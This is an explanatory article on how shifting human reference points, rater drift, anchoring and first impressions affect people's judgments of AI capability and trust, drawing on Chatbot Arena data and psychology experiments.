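# How Shifting Human Baselines Distort Judgments of AI Capability and Trustworthiness

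## How a judgment of AI depends on what it is compared with

People judge an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing it with a reference point, such as the chatbot they used last year, what they had expected, or what a colleague could do without help. They may not be aware that they are making this comparison. Reference points change, so a system that impresses people one year can disappoint them the next, even if the system itself has not changed. This makes opinions about AI hard to interpret, because a fall in ratings may mean that a system got worse or only that its users came to expect more.

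Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, type a question, read answers from two unnamed chatbots side by side, and vote for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". Many of the chatbots were frozen models, which are versions that do not change, such as a dated release. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that voters chose "both are bad" more and more often for the same pairs of frozen models between May 2023 and August 2024. Because the models had not changed, the cause had to be the voters, their questions or the site.

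Votes on this site mix two kinds of judgment. "Both are bad" is an absolute judgment, which compares something with a standard the judge has in mind, like "good enough" or "4 out of 5". "A is better than B" is a relative judgment, which compares two things seen together. Standard drift is a change over time in the verdicts judges give on an unchanged item. Verdicts don't always become harsher. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), scientists' ratings of one unchanged research idea rose slightly between two rounds. A human baseline is people's measured performance on a task, which researchers use as a yardstick for AI. It is a test result rather than a standard in a judge's mind, but it can also change.

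### A model of a single verdict

Chen and colleagues describe a vote with a very small model. A judge reads two answers and perceives their qualities, qa and qb. The judge also holds a threshold r, the quality an answer must reach before the judge accepts it. The judge rejects both answers if

max(qa, qb) < r

which means that even the better one falls short. Otherwise the better answer wins. (The formula leaves ties aside.)

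Suppose that answer A has a quality of 55 and answer B a quality of 60, on an invented scale from 0 to 100.

| Threshold r | Is A (55) acceptable? | Is B (60) acceptable? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | yes | yes | B wins |
| 58 | no | yes | B wins |
| 65 | no | no | both are bad |

B is five points better than A in every row, so the ranking never changes. A higher standard can change only whether each answer is good enough. When the standard rises from 50 to 58, A becomes unacceptable, but the vote stays the same because it depends only on whether the better answer passes. A standard can therefore rise for some time before the change shows up in the vote counts.

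The judge can also reach the bottom row without a higher threshold. If r stays at 58 but the judge reads more closely, spots an error in each answer and marks both down by five points, the perceived qualities fall to 50 and 55, and the judge again rejects both. Chen and colleagues call a judge "pickier" in either case, and they acknowledge that one cannot tell from the votes whether the threshold rose or the scrutiny increased. Harder questions could produce the same vote even if the judge didn't change, since both models would then write worse answers.

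The formula also does not guarantee a stable ranking, even with thousands of votes. Suppose the stronger of two AI models wins 60 of 100 easy questions and 80 of 100 hard ones, or 70% overall. If voters raise their threshold until they reject every answer to the hard questions, only the easy ones still produce a winner. The stronger model's share drops to 60%, although no voter has changed their mind about which answer is better. Chen and colleagues therefore base their prediction of a stable ranking on an older idea in psychology, not on the formula. People can pick the better of two answers on a screen without relying on a remembered standard, so a drifting standard should have little effect on their choice.

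### What can move a verdict

Examiners have the same problem with essays and interviews. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) gives a formula in which the chance of a high mark depends on the candidate's ability minus the difficulty of the task, the severity of the rater and the average severity of all raters in that period. A further term covers how hard it is to move from each mark to the next. With an ability of 2, a difficulty of 0.5, a rater severity of 0.5 and a period severity of 0, the result is 1. If raters in general become half a point harsher over the year, it falls to 0.5. A drop in the candidate's ability to 1.5 would have the same effect on the marks, so someone has to hold one of the terms constant to tell the two changes apart. A fixed reference is an unchanged item that evaluators keep in an evaluation for this purpose.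 On Chatbot Arena, the frozen models can serve as fixed references.

With AI, at least five things can move a verdict, and each should leave its own pattern.

| What changed | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|
| The system | Verdicts on that system worsen while verdicts on others hold, and it loses more often to rivals that have not changed |
| The tasks | Verdicts on many systems worsen together, but the trend shrinks when analysts compare like questions with like |
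| Who is judging | The average moves, while each judge who stays gives the same verdicts as before |
| How strict or attentive each judge is | The same judge gives the same unchanged thing a different verdict later. Greater strictness moves absolute judgments on all systems and mostly spares relative ones; inattention pushes choices between two answers towards a coin toss |
| The human performance used for comparison | The system's own score stays put, and only its place above or below people changes |

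Testing specialists have names for some of these shifts. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* distinguishes "rater drift", in which the judges change, from "item drift", in which the tasks change.

In practice, harsh judgments from newcomers can have two explanations. Early adopters of a product tend to like it more than later buyers do, so a growing audience can lower the average even if no individual changes. But newcomers may also be stricter because they have already used better AI elsewhere. Adaptation-level theory would predict this, since it ties a person's standard to accumulated experience. Repeated judgments from the same person are better evidence, but Uto's simplest formula cannot use them fully because it has a single severity term for all raters in each period. Finer versions give each rater a separate severity at each point in time.

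A judge can also change in ways other than strictness. Medical researchers know this from asking patients to rate their own health, and Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, describe three forms of it:

- *Recalibration* is a change in the person's internal scale. A patient rates chronic back pain at 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After an attack of renal colic, a severe pain from the kidney, the patient rates the same back pain at 3.
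- *Reprioritization* is a change in what matters most. After a disabling car crash, good relationships may count for more in a person's quality of life than physical functioning does.
- *Reconceptualization* is a change in what the word means to the person. Someone who has been through depression may start to count exhaustion as part of mental health.

Recalibration is close to a change in r. Reprioritization fits the threshold model less well, because the model gives each answer a single value for quality. If users stop caring about fluent prose and start caring about correct facts, a fluent but inaccurate chatbot can fall below a dull but accurate one in their ranking, even though neither has changed. A change in ranking therefore doesn't prove that a system changed, though a stable ranking is some evidence that users' priorities have not.

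*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the human baseline depends heavily on how researchers test people. The study drew 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, and put them to 153 participants. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds, and read the question only afterwards, answered 66.9% correctly. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked answered 81.0% correctly. Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second, so seven models were above or below human level depending on which human score they were compared with. Of the 101 benchmark reports that the study checked, 52 gave no human baseline, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many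 people they tested, what qualifications those people had, how they recruited them and how much time they gave them.

People's abilities also change, partly because of AI. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes research on professional play in the board game Go, which found that the quality of players' decisions was roughly level until a strong free program appeared in early 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. In the paper's own analysis of 11.6 million decisions by elite chess players, quality improved mostly steadily over four decades, so a program had to play better to surpass the best humans in 2021 than in 1985.

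The human baseline may also fall. If using AI makes doctors worse at working without it, AI will look better in later trials that compare it with unaided doctors. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a Polish study of 19 doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. Zhou is cautious about this result because the patients before and after differed and the study was not an experiment. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of such a tool, and found no loss of skill. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least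 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after. The studies differ in that the Norwegian doctors stopped using the tool in the last phase, while the Polish clinics kept using it for some examinations. A decline in unaided skill looks possible, but there is little evidence for it.

### Errors in both directions

The phrase "shifting baseline syndrome" comes from fisheries science. Pauly (1995), in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes the fish stocks at the start of its own career as the normal state of the sea. It measures losses only from there, and the earlier losses drop out of sight. The essay was a one-page filler. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, Pauly recalls writing it quickly because another contributor had failed to deliver.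 (Pauly's "baseline" is a reference point, not a human baseline.)

Later work gives the idea some support. In *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, Soga and Gaston (2024) collected 73 studies of how people of different ages perceive their environment. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 of the 64 measures that showed a clear direction. This count ignores the size and statistical significance of each difference, and most of the people surveyed worked in fishing, farming and other primary industries. *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions* separates "generational amnesia", in which younger and older people perceive ecological change differently, from "personal amnesia", in which one person's sense of change does not match what happened. Similarly, judgments can shift because different people are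 judging or because the same person has changed.

As fish stocks shrink, people come to see smaller stocks as normal and overlook the loss. AI has been improving, so people's reference point for it tends to rise, which hides the gain. A user who has grown used to answers of quality 70 goes back to a tool that still produces 55 and concludes that it has declined. People can just as easily overrate AI. Someone whose only comparison is a clumsy assistant from years ago may find an answer of quality 55 marvellous when the job needs 80.

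Rising standards can hide progress across a whole field. In Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Deni Ellis Béchard reports a friend's suggestion that most people in 1995 would have called the AI of 2025 humanlike. Béchard also notes that chess, once a stand-in for thinking, mattered less in discussions of intelligence after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. This shift was not all forgetfulness, since Deep Blue calculated 200 million moves a second and people could fairly conclude that winning at chess took less general intelligence than they had supposed.

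Outdated beliefs about AI can hide real progress even when people's standards haven't risen. Someone who watched a chatbot fail at arithmetic in 2023 may never test a current one on it, or may attribute a correct answer to luck. Experience with older systems can make new ones look better by comparison, but it can also lead people to expect too little when they use it to predict what new systems can do.

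### Judging capability and deciding to trust

How capable a system is and whether to trust it are different questions. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) treats trust as a state of mind in the user and trustworthiness as a property of the system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, add reliance, the behaviour of acting on the system's advice. The three do not always occur together. For example, a person may think highly of a chatbot and still sensibly refuse to let it set a drug dose, or may distrust a system at work but have to use it.

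Trust is calibrated when a user's confidence in a system matches what the system can and cannot do. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) credits the term to Lee and See and calls the two kinds of miscalibration overtrust and undertrust. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes a stricter condition from automation research, that the system's trustworthiness must cause the trust. A user who trusts an accurate system because it writes politely has the right amount of trust only by luck. According to the same paper, researchers usually test calibration by varying how trustworthy a tool is and measuring how much people rely on it.

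But users can accept a system's advice exactly as often as it is right and still make poor decisions. If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100 and a user accepts its advice in 80 cases picked at random, the user will on average accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones. Raees and Papangelis therefore reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Comparing the system with last year's model does not help users do that. The system looks superb beside a predecessor that was right half the time, but it is still wrong in one case out of five.

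## Psychology experiments on adaptation, contrast and anchoring

Psychologists studied shifting reference points long before chatbots existed, mostly with lifted weights, coloured dots and guesses at quantities. In a laboratory, the experimenter controls what people see and knows that the thing they are judging has not changed, conditions that rarely hold for AI products.

### Adaptation level

The psychologist Harry Helson set out one influential account in the book *Adaptation-Level Theory* (1964). A person who lifts a series of weights and calls each one light or heavy has a neutral point, a weight that feels like neither. This is the adaptation level, A, and Helson's formula for it is

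A = S^a × B^b × P^c

S is the average of the series the person is judging, B is the background (such as another weight the person lifts between judgments), and P is what remains of past experience. The exponents a, b and c set how much each one counts and add up to 1, so A is a weighted geometric mean. The geometric mean of 100 and 400 grams, equally weighted, is 200 grams, while the ordinary average is 250. A geometric mean suits senses that respond to ratios, for which going from 100 to 200 grams feels like about the same step as going from 200 to 400.

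Suppose that someone is reading chatbot answers with an average quality of 60, against a background of 50 and past experience of 20, and that the exponents are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The adaptation level is about 42, so an answer of quality 50 seems good. If past experience rises to 50, the adaptation level rises to about 55, and the same answer now seems poor. (The numbers are invented, and quality is not a physical magnitude like weight, so the example only illustrates the mechanism.)

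The formula also produces a contrast effect, since a heavier series raises A, the neutral point, and makes any given weight feel lighter. How fast this happens depends on the exponents. If the exponent on past experience is large, one more encounter hardly moves the neutral point. Chen and colleagues therefore predicted that seeing a strong chatbot would not make a person's next vote much harsher, a prediction they could test on Chatbot Arena.

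P, the residue of a person's past experience, is the weak part of the theory. Nobody can observe it directly, so researchers tend to infer it from the same judgments the theory is supposed to explain.

### Range and rank

Allen Parducci proposed a different rule in *Category judgment* (1965), a paper on how people sort things into categories such as "small" and "large". In this range-frequency theory, a judgment J is a compromise between two positions:

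J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position in the range, measured as its distance from the lowest item divided by the distance between the lowest and highest items. F is its rank, scaled from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. The weight w sets how much R counts relative to F.

The table gives ratings for one unchanged AI system of quality 60 in five contexts, with w = 0.5. The rating is 1 + 4J, which puts J on a scale from 1 to 5.

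| Qualities the judge has met | R | F | J | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 40, 50, 60, 80, 100 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 2.7 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 100 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 3.6 |
| 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 61, 62, 63, 64 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| 0, 40, 50, 60, 80, 100 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3.4 |

In the second row, the system's rating is almost halved because stronger systems have replaced weaker ones. The third and fourth rows add systems to the first. Adding one outstanding system lowers the rating by 1.4 points, mostly by stretching the range. Adding four that are barely better than the rated system lowers its rating nearly as much, because they push it down the ranking. The last row adds a terrible system to the second row, and the rating recovers from 2.7 to 3.4 although no system has improved. Listening tests of synthetic speech show similar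 range effects.

The theory does not specify which items belong in the context. For a chatbot user, the context might be every chatbot they have ever tried or only the ones they used this week, and the predicted rating depends on which set is used. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, write that it is unclear whether such shifts change people's categories permanently or fade when the local context changes.

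### When the thing people look for becomes rare

In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed Harvard students coloured dots, one at a time for half a second, and asked whether each was blue. The dots came in 100 shades from purple to blue, and at first half of them came from the blue half of that range. After 200 dots, the researchers reduced that share in steps to 6% for some participants and left it at 50% for the others. Participants who kept seeing the same mix classified the shades at the end as they had at the start. Those who saw fewer blue dots began to call some purplish shades blue, including some they had earlier said were not blue.

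Six more studies varied the set-up.

| Study | People analysed | What the researchers changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | Blue dots became rare | People called more shades blue |
| 2 | 39 | They announced that blue dots would become rarer | The same shift |
| 3 | 91 | They asked some people to stay consistent, and offered some of those a bonus | The shift persisted in every group |
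| 4 | 37 | Blue dots became rare abruptly for some people | About the same shift as with a gradual change |
| 5 | 22 | Blue dots became more common | People called fewer shades blue |
| 6 | 48 | Threatening faces became rare | People saw threats in milder faces |
| 7 | 84 | Unethical research proposals became rare | People rejected more ambiguous proposals |

The chance of a bonus reduced the shift by roughly a third in Study 3, where the five most consistent participants each got $10. In the statistical model, the difference from the stable group was about 22 for people without special instructions and 15 for people who were asked to be consistent and had a chance of the bonus. It was 28 for people who were only asked to be consistent, so the request alone did not reduce the shift.

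Study 7 comes closest to evaluating AI, because participants read short proposals and approved or rejected them. A separate group had rated the proposals beforehand. One ambiguous proposal involved giving people a plant that would cause itching but was described as a remedy for it. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, participants became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. If people judge AI answers in the same way, they may start to count small flaws as failures once serious failures are rare. But all seven studies used small groups of students at one university, who gave hundreds of quick answers in a session.

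Range-frequency theory can explain the direction of the shift. Suppose w is 0.5 and a judge counts only the recent dots. When the two halves are equally common, the middle shade's R and F are both 0.5. When 94% of the dots are purplish, the same shade is bluer than 94% of what the judge sees, so F rises to 0.94 and J to 0.72. If the judge still says "blue" whenever J exceeds 0.5, the boundary moves from about the 50th shade to about the 35th.

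Some evidence directly supports this explanation. Albrecht and Spektor report that in a 2022 follow-up, Levari also widened the range of the rare category so that ambiguous items kept their relative position, and the effect shrank or disappeared. Mühlbauer, in *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, replicated the colour effect in two experiments and found that both range-frequency theory and a rival, criterion-setting theory could predict its size and course. A simpler possibility is that each answer depends partly on the dots and answers just before it. People show this dependence even when the mix is constant, and its strength then predicts how large the shift will be when the mix changes.

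Feedback seems to matter more than warnings or payment. People who search for rare targets, such as airport screeners and radiologists, tend to miss more of them, which is the opposite of the error Levari's students made. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) had the same people do the dot task with and without feedback. When blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called more shades blue without feedback, and fewer when they learned after each dot whether they had been right. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are false alarms and become more cautious.

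In a second experiment, on rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had first done the task with feedback did not show the shift found by Levari and colleagues. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, found the cautious pattern when people received feedback. Without feedback, it found only a weak shift in the opposite direction, which was not statistically reliable.

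The effect also varies between people and with what they are judging. In *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization*, Dolan (2022) reports an experiment in which seeing mostly thin bodies changed what women considered a normal body weight. According to Albrecht and Spektor, the effect seems to occur in judgments of women's bodies but not men's, which is hard to explain by exposure alone. In *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Ammalainen and Eppinger note that some people, particularly older adults, do not show the effect. The effect is real, but it does not reliably predict how every user's standard for AI will move.

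### Anchoring

Judgments move away from what came before in a contrast effect and towards it in an anchoring effect. In the classic demonstration of anchoring, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got 10 from the wheel and 45 in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

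People can also supply the anchor themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 or the same product in descending order. The median estimate was 512 for the ascending order and 2,250 for the descending order, while the correct answer is 40,320. Students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't raise the result far enough.

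Anchoring has held up better than many findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, the report of the Many Labs project, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and 10 of the effects replicated consistently. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka describe the project's results for classic anchoring tasks as robust, but they found that anchoring studies of what people would pay for a product had given inconsistent results. Warning people about anchoring doesn't seem to reduce it, according to *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, in which Röseler, Bögler and colleagues repeated earlier experiments.

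In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) used an obviously random anchor, much like the original wheel. An on-screen slot machine gave 512 people in Prague a number from 1 to 1,000 for each of 13 objects, such as the Eiffel Tower or the longest ship. They said whether each object was larger or smaller than its number in metres, then estimated the sizes after finishing all 13 comparisons. Going from the lowest anchor to the highest raised the average estimate by about 234 metres (95% confidence interval 173 to 294).

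Researchers still disagree about what causes anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people adjust in one direction away from it. According to the selective accessibility model, comparing something with the anchor brings to mind facts that fit the anchor. Someone judging a tower's height, for example, might recall how tall it looked in a photograph. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) argues that people's reluctance to give extreme answers also contributes.

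### Different perception or different use of the scale

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued in 2012 for another explanation of anchoring, in which an anchor changes how people use the response scale but not their impression of the object. Someone who has just considered 800 metres finds 300 metres a small number, so they give a larger one to express the same impression of the Eiffel Tower. On this account, anchoring is a contrast effect between numbers. The main objection to all this research is that ratings may work the same way. A chatbot whose rating drops from 5 to 3 may seem just as good to its users as before, if only the meaning of "5" has changed.

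Frederick and Mochon found good evidence that anchors distort how people use a scale. In their studies, estimating a raccoon's weight affected people's next estimate of a giraffe's weight, but a number on one scale usually did not affect estimates on another.

Bahník tested this account. If an anchor distorts the scale only until another number appears, twelve intervening questions in metres should have removed its effect. The effect stayed strong. The anchor for the previous object had no reliable influence, and the previous estimate had only a small and uncertain one. Scale distortion is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of ordinary anchoring. Bahník acknowledges that the account could still hold if participants remembered their anchors or treated each object as having its own scale.

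The dot experiments raise the same problem. Lyu and colleagues separated two quantities from signal detection theory, the standard method for analysing yes-or-no judgments. Sensitivity is how well a person tells the two kinds of item apart, and the criterion is how readily they say "yes". Suppose someone calls 80% of the bluish dots and 20% of the purplish dots blue. If the criterion loosens but sensitivity stays the same, those figures might rise to 91% and 37%. Lyu and colleagues found that the criterion moved in this way while sensitivity stayed roughly the same.

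That seems to support a change in labelling, but it doesn't rule out a change in how the dots look. If every dot had come to look a little bluer, people would still tell the shades apart equally well, and the analysis would again show only a moved criterion. Mühlbauer tried to avoid this problem by asking people how similar colours were, without naming any categories. Similarity judgments also shifted when 90% of the colours came from one category. This suggests that more than the use of the word "blue" changes, although the result comes from a short conference abstract and concerns colours, not texts or machines.

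The difference matters when somebody acts on a rating. Suppose a company replaces any chatbot that users rate below 4, and an unchanged chatbot falls from 5 to 2.7. If users have only changed what they mean by the numbers, the company replaces a product that still satisfies them just as much. If the chatbot really seems worse to them, they may leave, even though it does their work as well as before. To tell the two cases apart, the company would need to look at what users do, such as whether they keep using the chatbot.

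The dispute matters less in practice when the label is itself the decision. If a review board rejects a proposal as unethical, the study stops, whether the proposal looked worse to the members or they applied the word "unethical" more broadly. Similarly, when a developer trains a model on answers that people marked "acceptable" or "unacceptable", labels from two different years may reflect two different standards, whatever the psychological cause.

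### Predictions for judgments of AI

Range-frequency theory implies that absolute judgments should drift more than relative ones. In the earlier table, systems of quality 50 and 60 get ratings of 4 and 5 in the first row, but 1.8 and 2.7 in the second. Both ratings fall, but the better system still gets the higher one, because R and F both rise with quality within any one context. Someone choosing between the two should therefore still prefer the better system, as Chen and colleagues also predicted.

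Helson's and Parducci's theories both predict that an unchanged AI system will get worse ratings as people become familiar with better systems. This doesn't mean every score will fall, because something other than adaptation can push ratings up. Chen and colleagues mention an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

The feedback experiments suggest a further difference between tasks, though nobody in these studies judged an AI system. A programmer whose code crashes quickly finds out that the chatbot was wrong, while a reader of a fluent summary may never find out. If the laboratory results carry over, then as real errors become rarer, people's tendency to see flaws should grow more for summaries than for code.

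Anchoring could bias judgments of AI in the opposite direction from contrast. Someone who has read that a chatbot is right 95% of the time will probably give a higher estimate of its accuracy than someone who has read 60%, even if both have seen the same answers.

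## Experiments on first impressions and trust in AI

The first few answers someone gets from a new AI system could anchor their later judgments of it. If so, a user who sees the system's mistakes early will keep rating it lower than its full record deserves. Researchers have tested this by showing people the same outputs in different orders.

### Mistakes first or mistakes last

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, analysed the responses of 111 people who reviewed 40 photographs of insects and similar animals. Each photograph carried a name that supposedly came from an AI classifier, and 19 of the names were right. About half the participants had studied entomology for at least a year, and the rest knew little about it. Some saw all the correct names first and others saw all the wrong ones first. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every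 five photographs.

When the errors appeared affected experienced participants but made no reliable difference to novices, who overestimated the system either way, probably because they could not spot its errors. Experienced participants who saw the errors first started with low trust and mostly kept it, although the last 19 names were all correct. Only 8 of these 27 said their trust had risen slightly, and 11 said they had never trusted the system.

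Their average trust over the whole session was also lower, but that comparison proves little. Someone whose trust rating always matched the share of correct names so far would have averaged about 80% over the eight ratings in the correct-first group and 17% in the errors-first group, even though that share ended at 47.5% in both groups. The final judgments are a fairer test, because by then everyone had seen the same photographs. Experienced participants who had seen the errors first still gave lower estimates of accuracy. On the final trust questionnaire, the effect of order fell just short of statistical significance.

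A year later, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, used a working AI model that searched 30 cooking videos for actions such as cutting a carrot. They analysed results from 110 students who used it to check whether kitchen staff followed a list of rules. Four rules involved things the model recognised well, and four involved things it often got wrong. Students who saw its strengths first made more mistakes in the checks than those who saw its weaknesses first, but the latter group underestimated how well it recognised the things it was good at.

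The researchers conclude that early successes led students to rely on the model too much. Their evidence is indirect, since the timing of the successes did not change how many searches students made and accounted for only about 6% of the variation in mistakes. Students predicted the model's output correctly about 60% of the time with or without explanations of its answers, but those who had explanations were more confident.

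One possible remedy is to show newcomers a system's weaknesses. He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tried this in *To Err Is AI!*, in which 234 people used an AI system to spot fake reviews. A debugging exercise did not improve their estimates of the system's accuracy or their ability to rely on it appropriately, and the researchers warn that the exercise may anchor people towards relying on the system too little.

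The largest of these order experiments found much weaker effects. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, showed 359 people 40 blurred photographs in which a fictitious AI had drawn a box around a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The AI placed 60% of the boxes correctly in every group, but its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another and stayed at 60% for the third. Afterwards, the three groups gave it almost identical ratings for accuracy and trustworthiness, between 3.06 and 3.13 out of 7. Their behaviour differed slightly on hard images with a misplaced box, where people's final box overlapped the AI's by 19% in the group that saw most errors early and by 24% in the other two.

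In a second experiment, 354 people did two sessions and heard in between that the AI had been updated. Its accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone, and all three groups agreed with the AI about equally often. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they learn of an update. Participants could also see for themselves where most of the faces were, so a first impression of the AI could influence them less than in the cooking study.

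### Expectations before the first answer

People also bring expectations to a system they have never used. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a partner, either another person or an AI system. Two-thirds of them then learned the real scores. The researchers chose AI and human partners with about the same accuracy.

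Participants who never saw the scores placed the AI an average of 3.0 points above themselves, but other people only 0.8 points above. Those who saw the scores adjusted their estimates mostly within the first 4 to 6 sets. After 16 sets, they still rated accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people. For inaccurate partners, the gap was about 0.2 points.

Kelly and colleagues analysed these estimates with item response theory, the family of models to which Uto's formula for examiners belongs. The basic equation is

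x = f(a − d)

where x is the score on a set of questions, a is ability, d is the difficulty of the set, and f turns the difference into a score from 0 to 12 with some random noise. The researchers fitted the equation to participants' guesses as well as to real scores. In the first case, a is the ability that a participant believes the partner has.

They used this to test whether people credit an AI with one general ability or with a separate ability in each of the four topics (art history, video games, cities and maths). The model with separate abilities predicted new guesses slightly better, giving the guess a person actually made a typical probability of 18%, compared with 16% for the model with a single ability and 8% for picking one of the 13 possible scores at random. But participants expected an AI's abilities to be much more strongly correlated across topics than a person's, even though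 the real AI and human partners varied across topics in nearly the same way.

The analysis also suggests that people may judge another person against themselves, but judge an AI against a general idea of what AI can do. For human partners, the best model assumed that participants started from their own ability and adjusted up or down. For AI partners, a model that ignored the participant's own ability did slightly better.

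The AI partners in that study were language models from before 2023, and expectations may have changed since. Newer experiments still find that people start out trusting AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually a chatbot, that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen. The first of the paper's four experiments had 123 students. The chatbot was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the researchers then measured how much it swayed the student in the fifth.

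Across the four experiments, people's trust in chatbots became roughly calibrated only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With that feedback, they followed helpful chatbots 67% of the time and unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without it, they followed helpful chatbots 38% of the time and unhelpful ones 48%, so a bad record did not reduce a chatbot's influence. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors.

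### From one answer to other tasks

First impressions matter more if people extend them to tasks they have not seen the system do. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered a different question and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 responses covering questions from 79 benchmark tasks. When the researchers paired questions at random, most people did not change their estimate. The researchers then trained a small language model to predict when people would. It predicted an average 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

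Generalising in this way can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who sees the second model solve a hard problem may give it all their maths, and so get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

To estimate how often such misjudgments happen, Vafa and colleagues scored each belief as

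yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, b is the person's belief that it will be correct, and α is the weight on foreseeing a wrong answer. With α = 1, a person should use the model whenever b is above 50%. With α = 99, they should use it only above 99%. Of eight models, GPT-4 had the highest score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the lowest at the 99% threshold, 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored 0.392 at the higher threshold. That difference is small, and the beliefs came from the trained predictor, not from people choosing whether to use GPT-4. All eight models are also old now.

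*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI tool's errors affect people's choices about using it. In the study, 577 US adults saw the tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram. The attempts included one, three or five errors, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success paid $0.50. The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Errors on the simplest diagrams slightly lowered people's expectations of AI in a questionnaire, but did not reliably lower their bids.

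These bids moved less than the evidence did. If the tool kept succeeding at the rate people had seen, a chance to use it was worth $0.45 after one error in ten and $0.25 after five. That is a fall of 20 cents, while bids fell by only 6. (Participants had to write the instructions for the tool themselves, so those who bid low may have doubted their own skill.)

### Giving up on an algorithm after an error

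Before chatbots, the best-known result in this field was that people abandon software too quickly. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people in total. The task was to forecast how well business students would do or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. In four of the studies, that human was the participant. Human forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's for students and 90 to 97% more for airlines.

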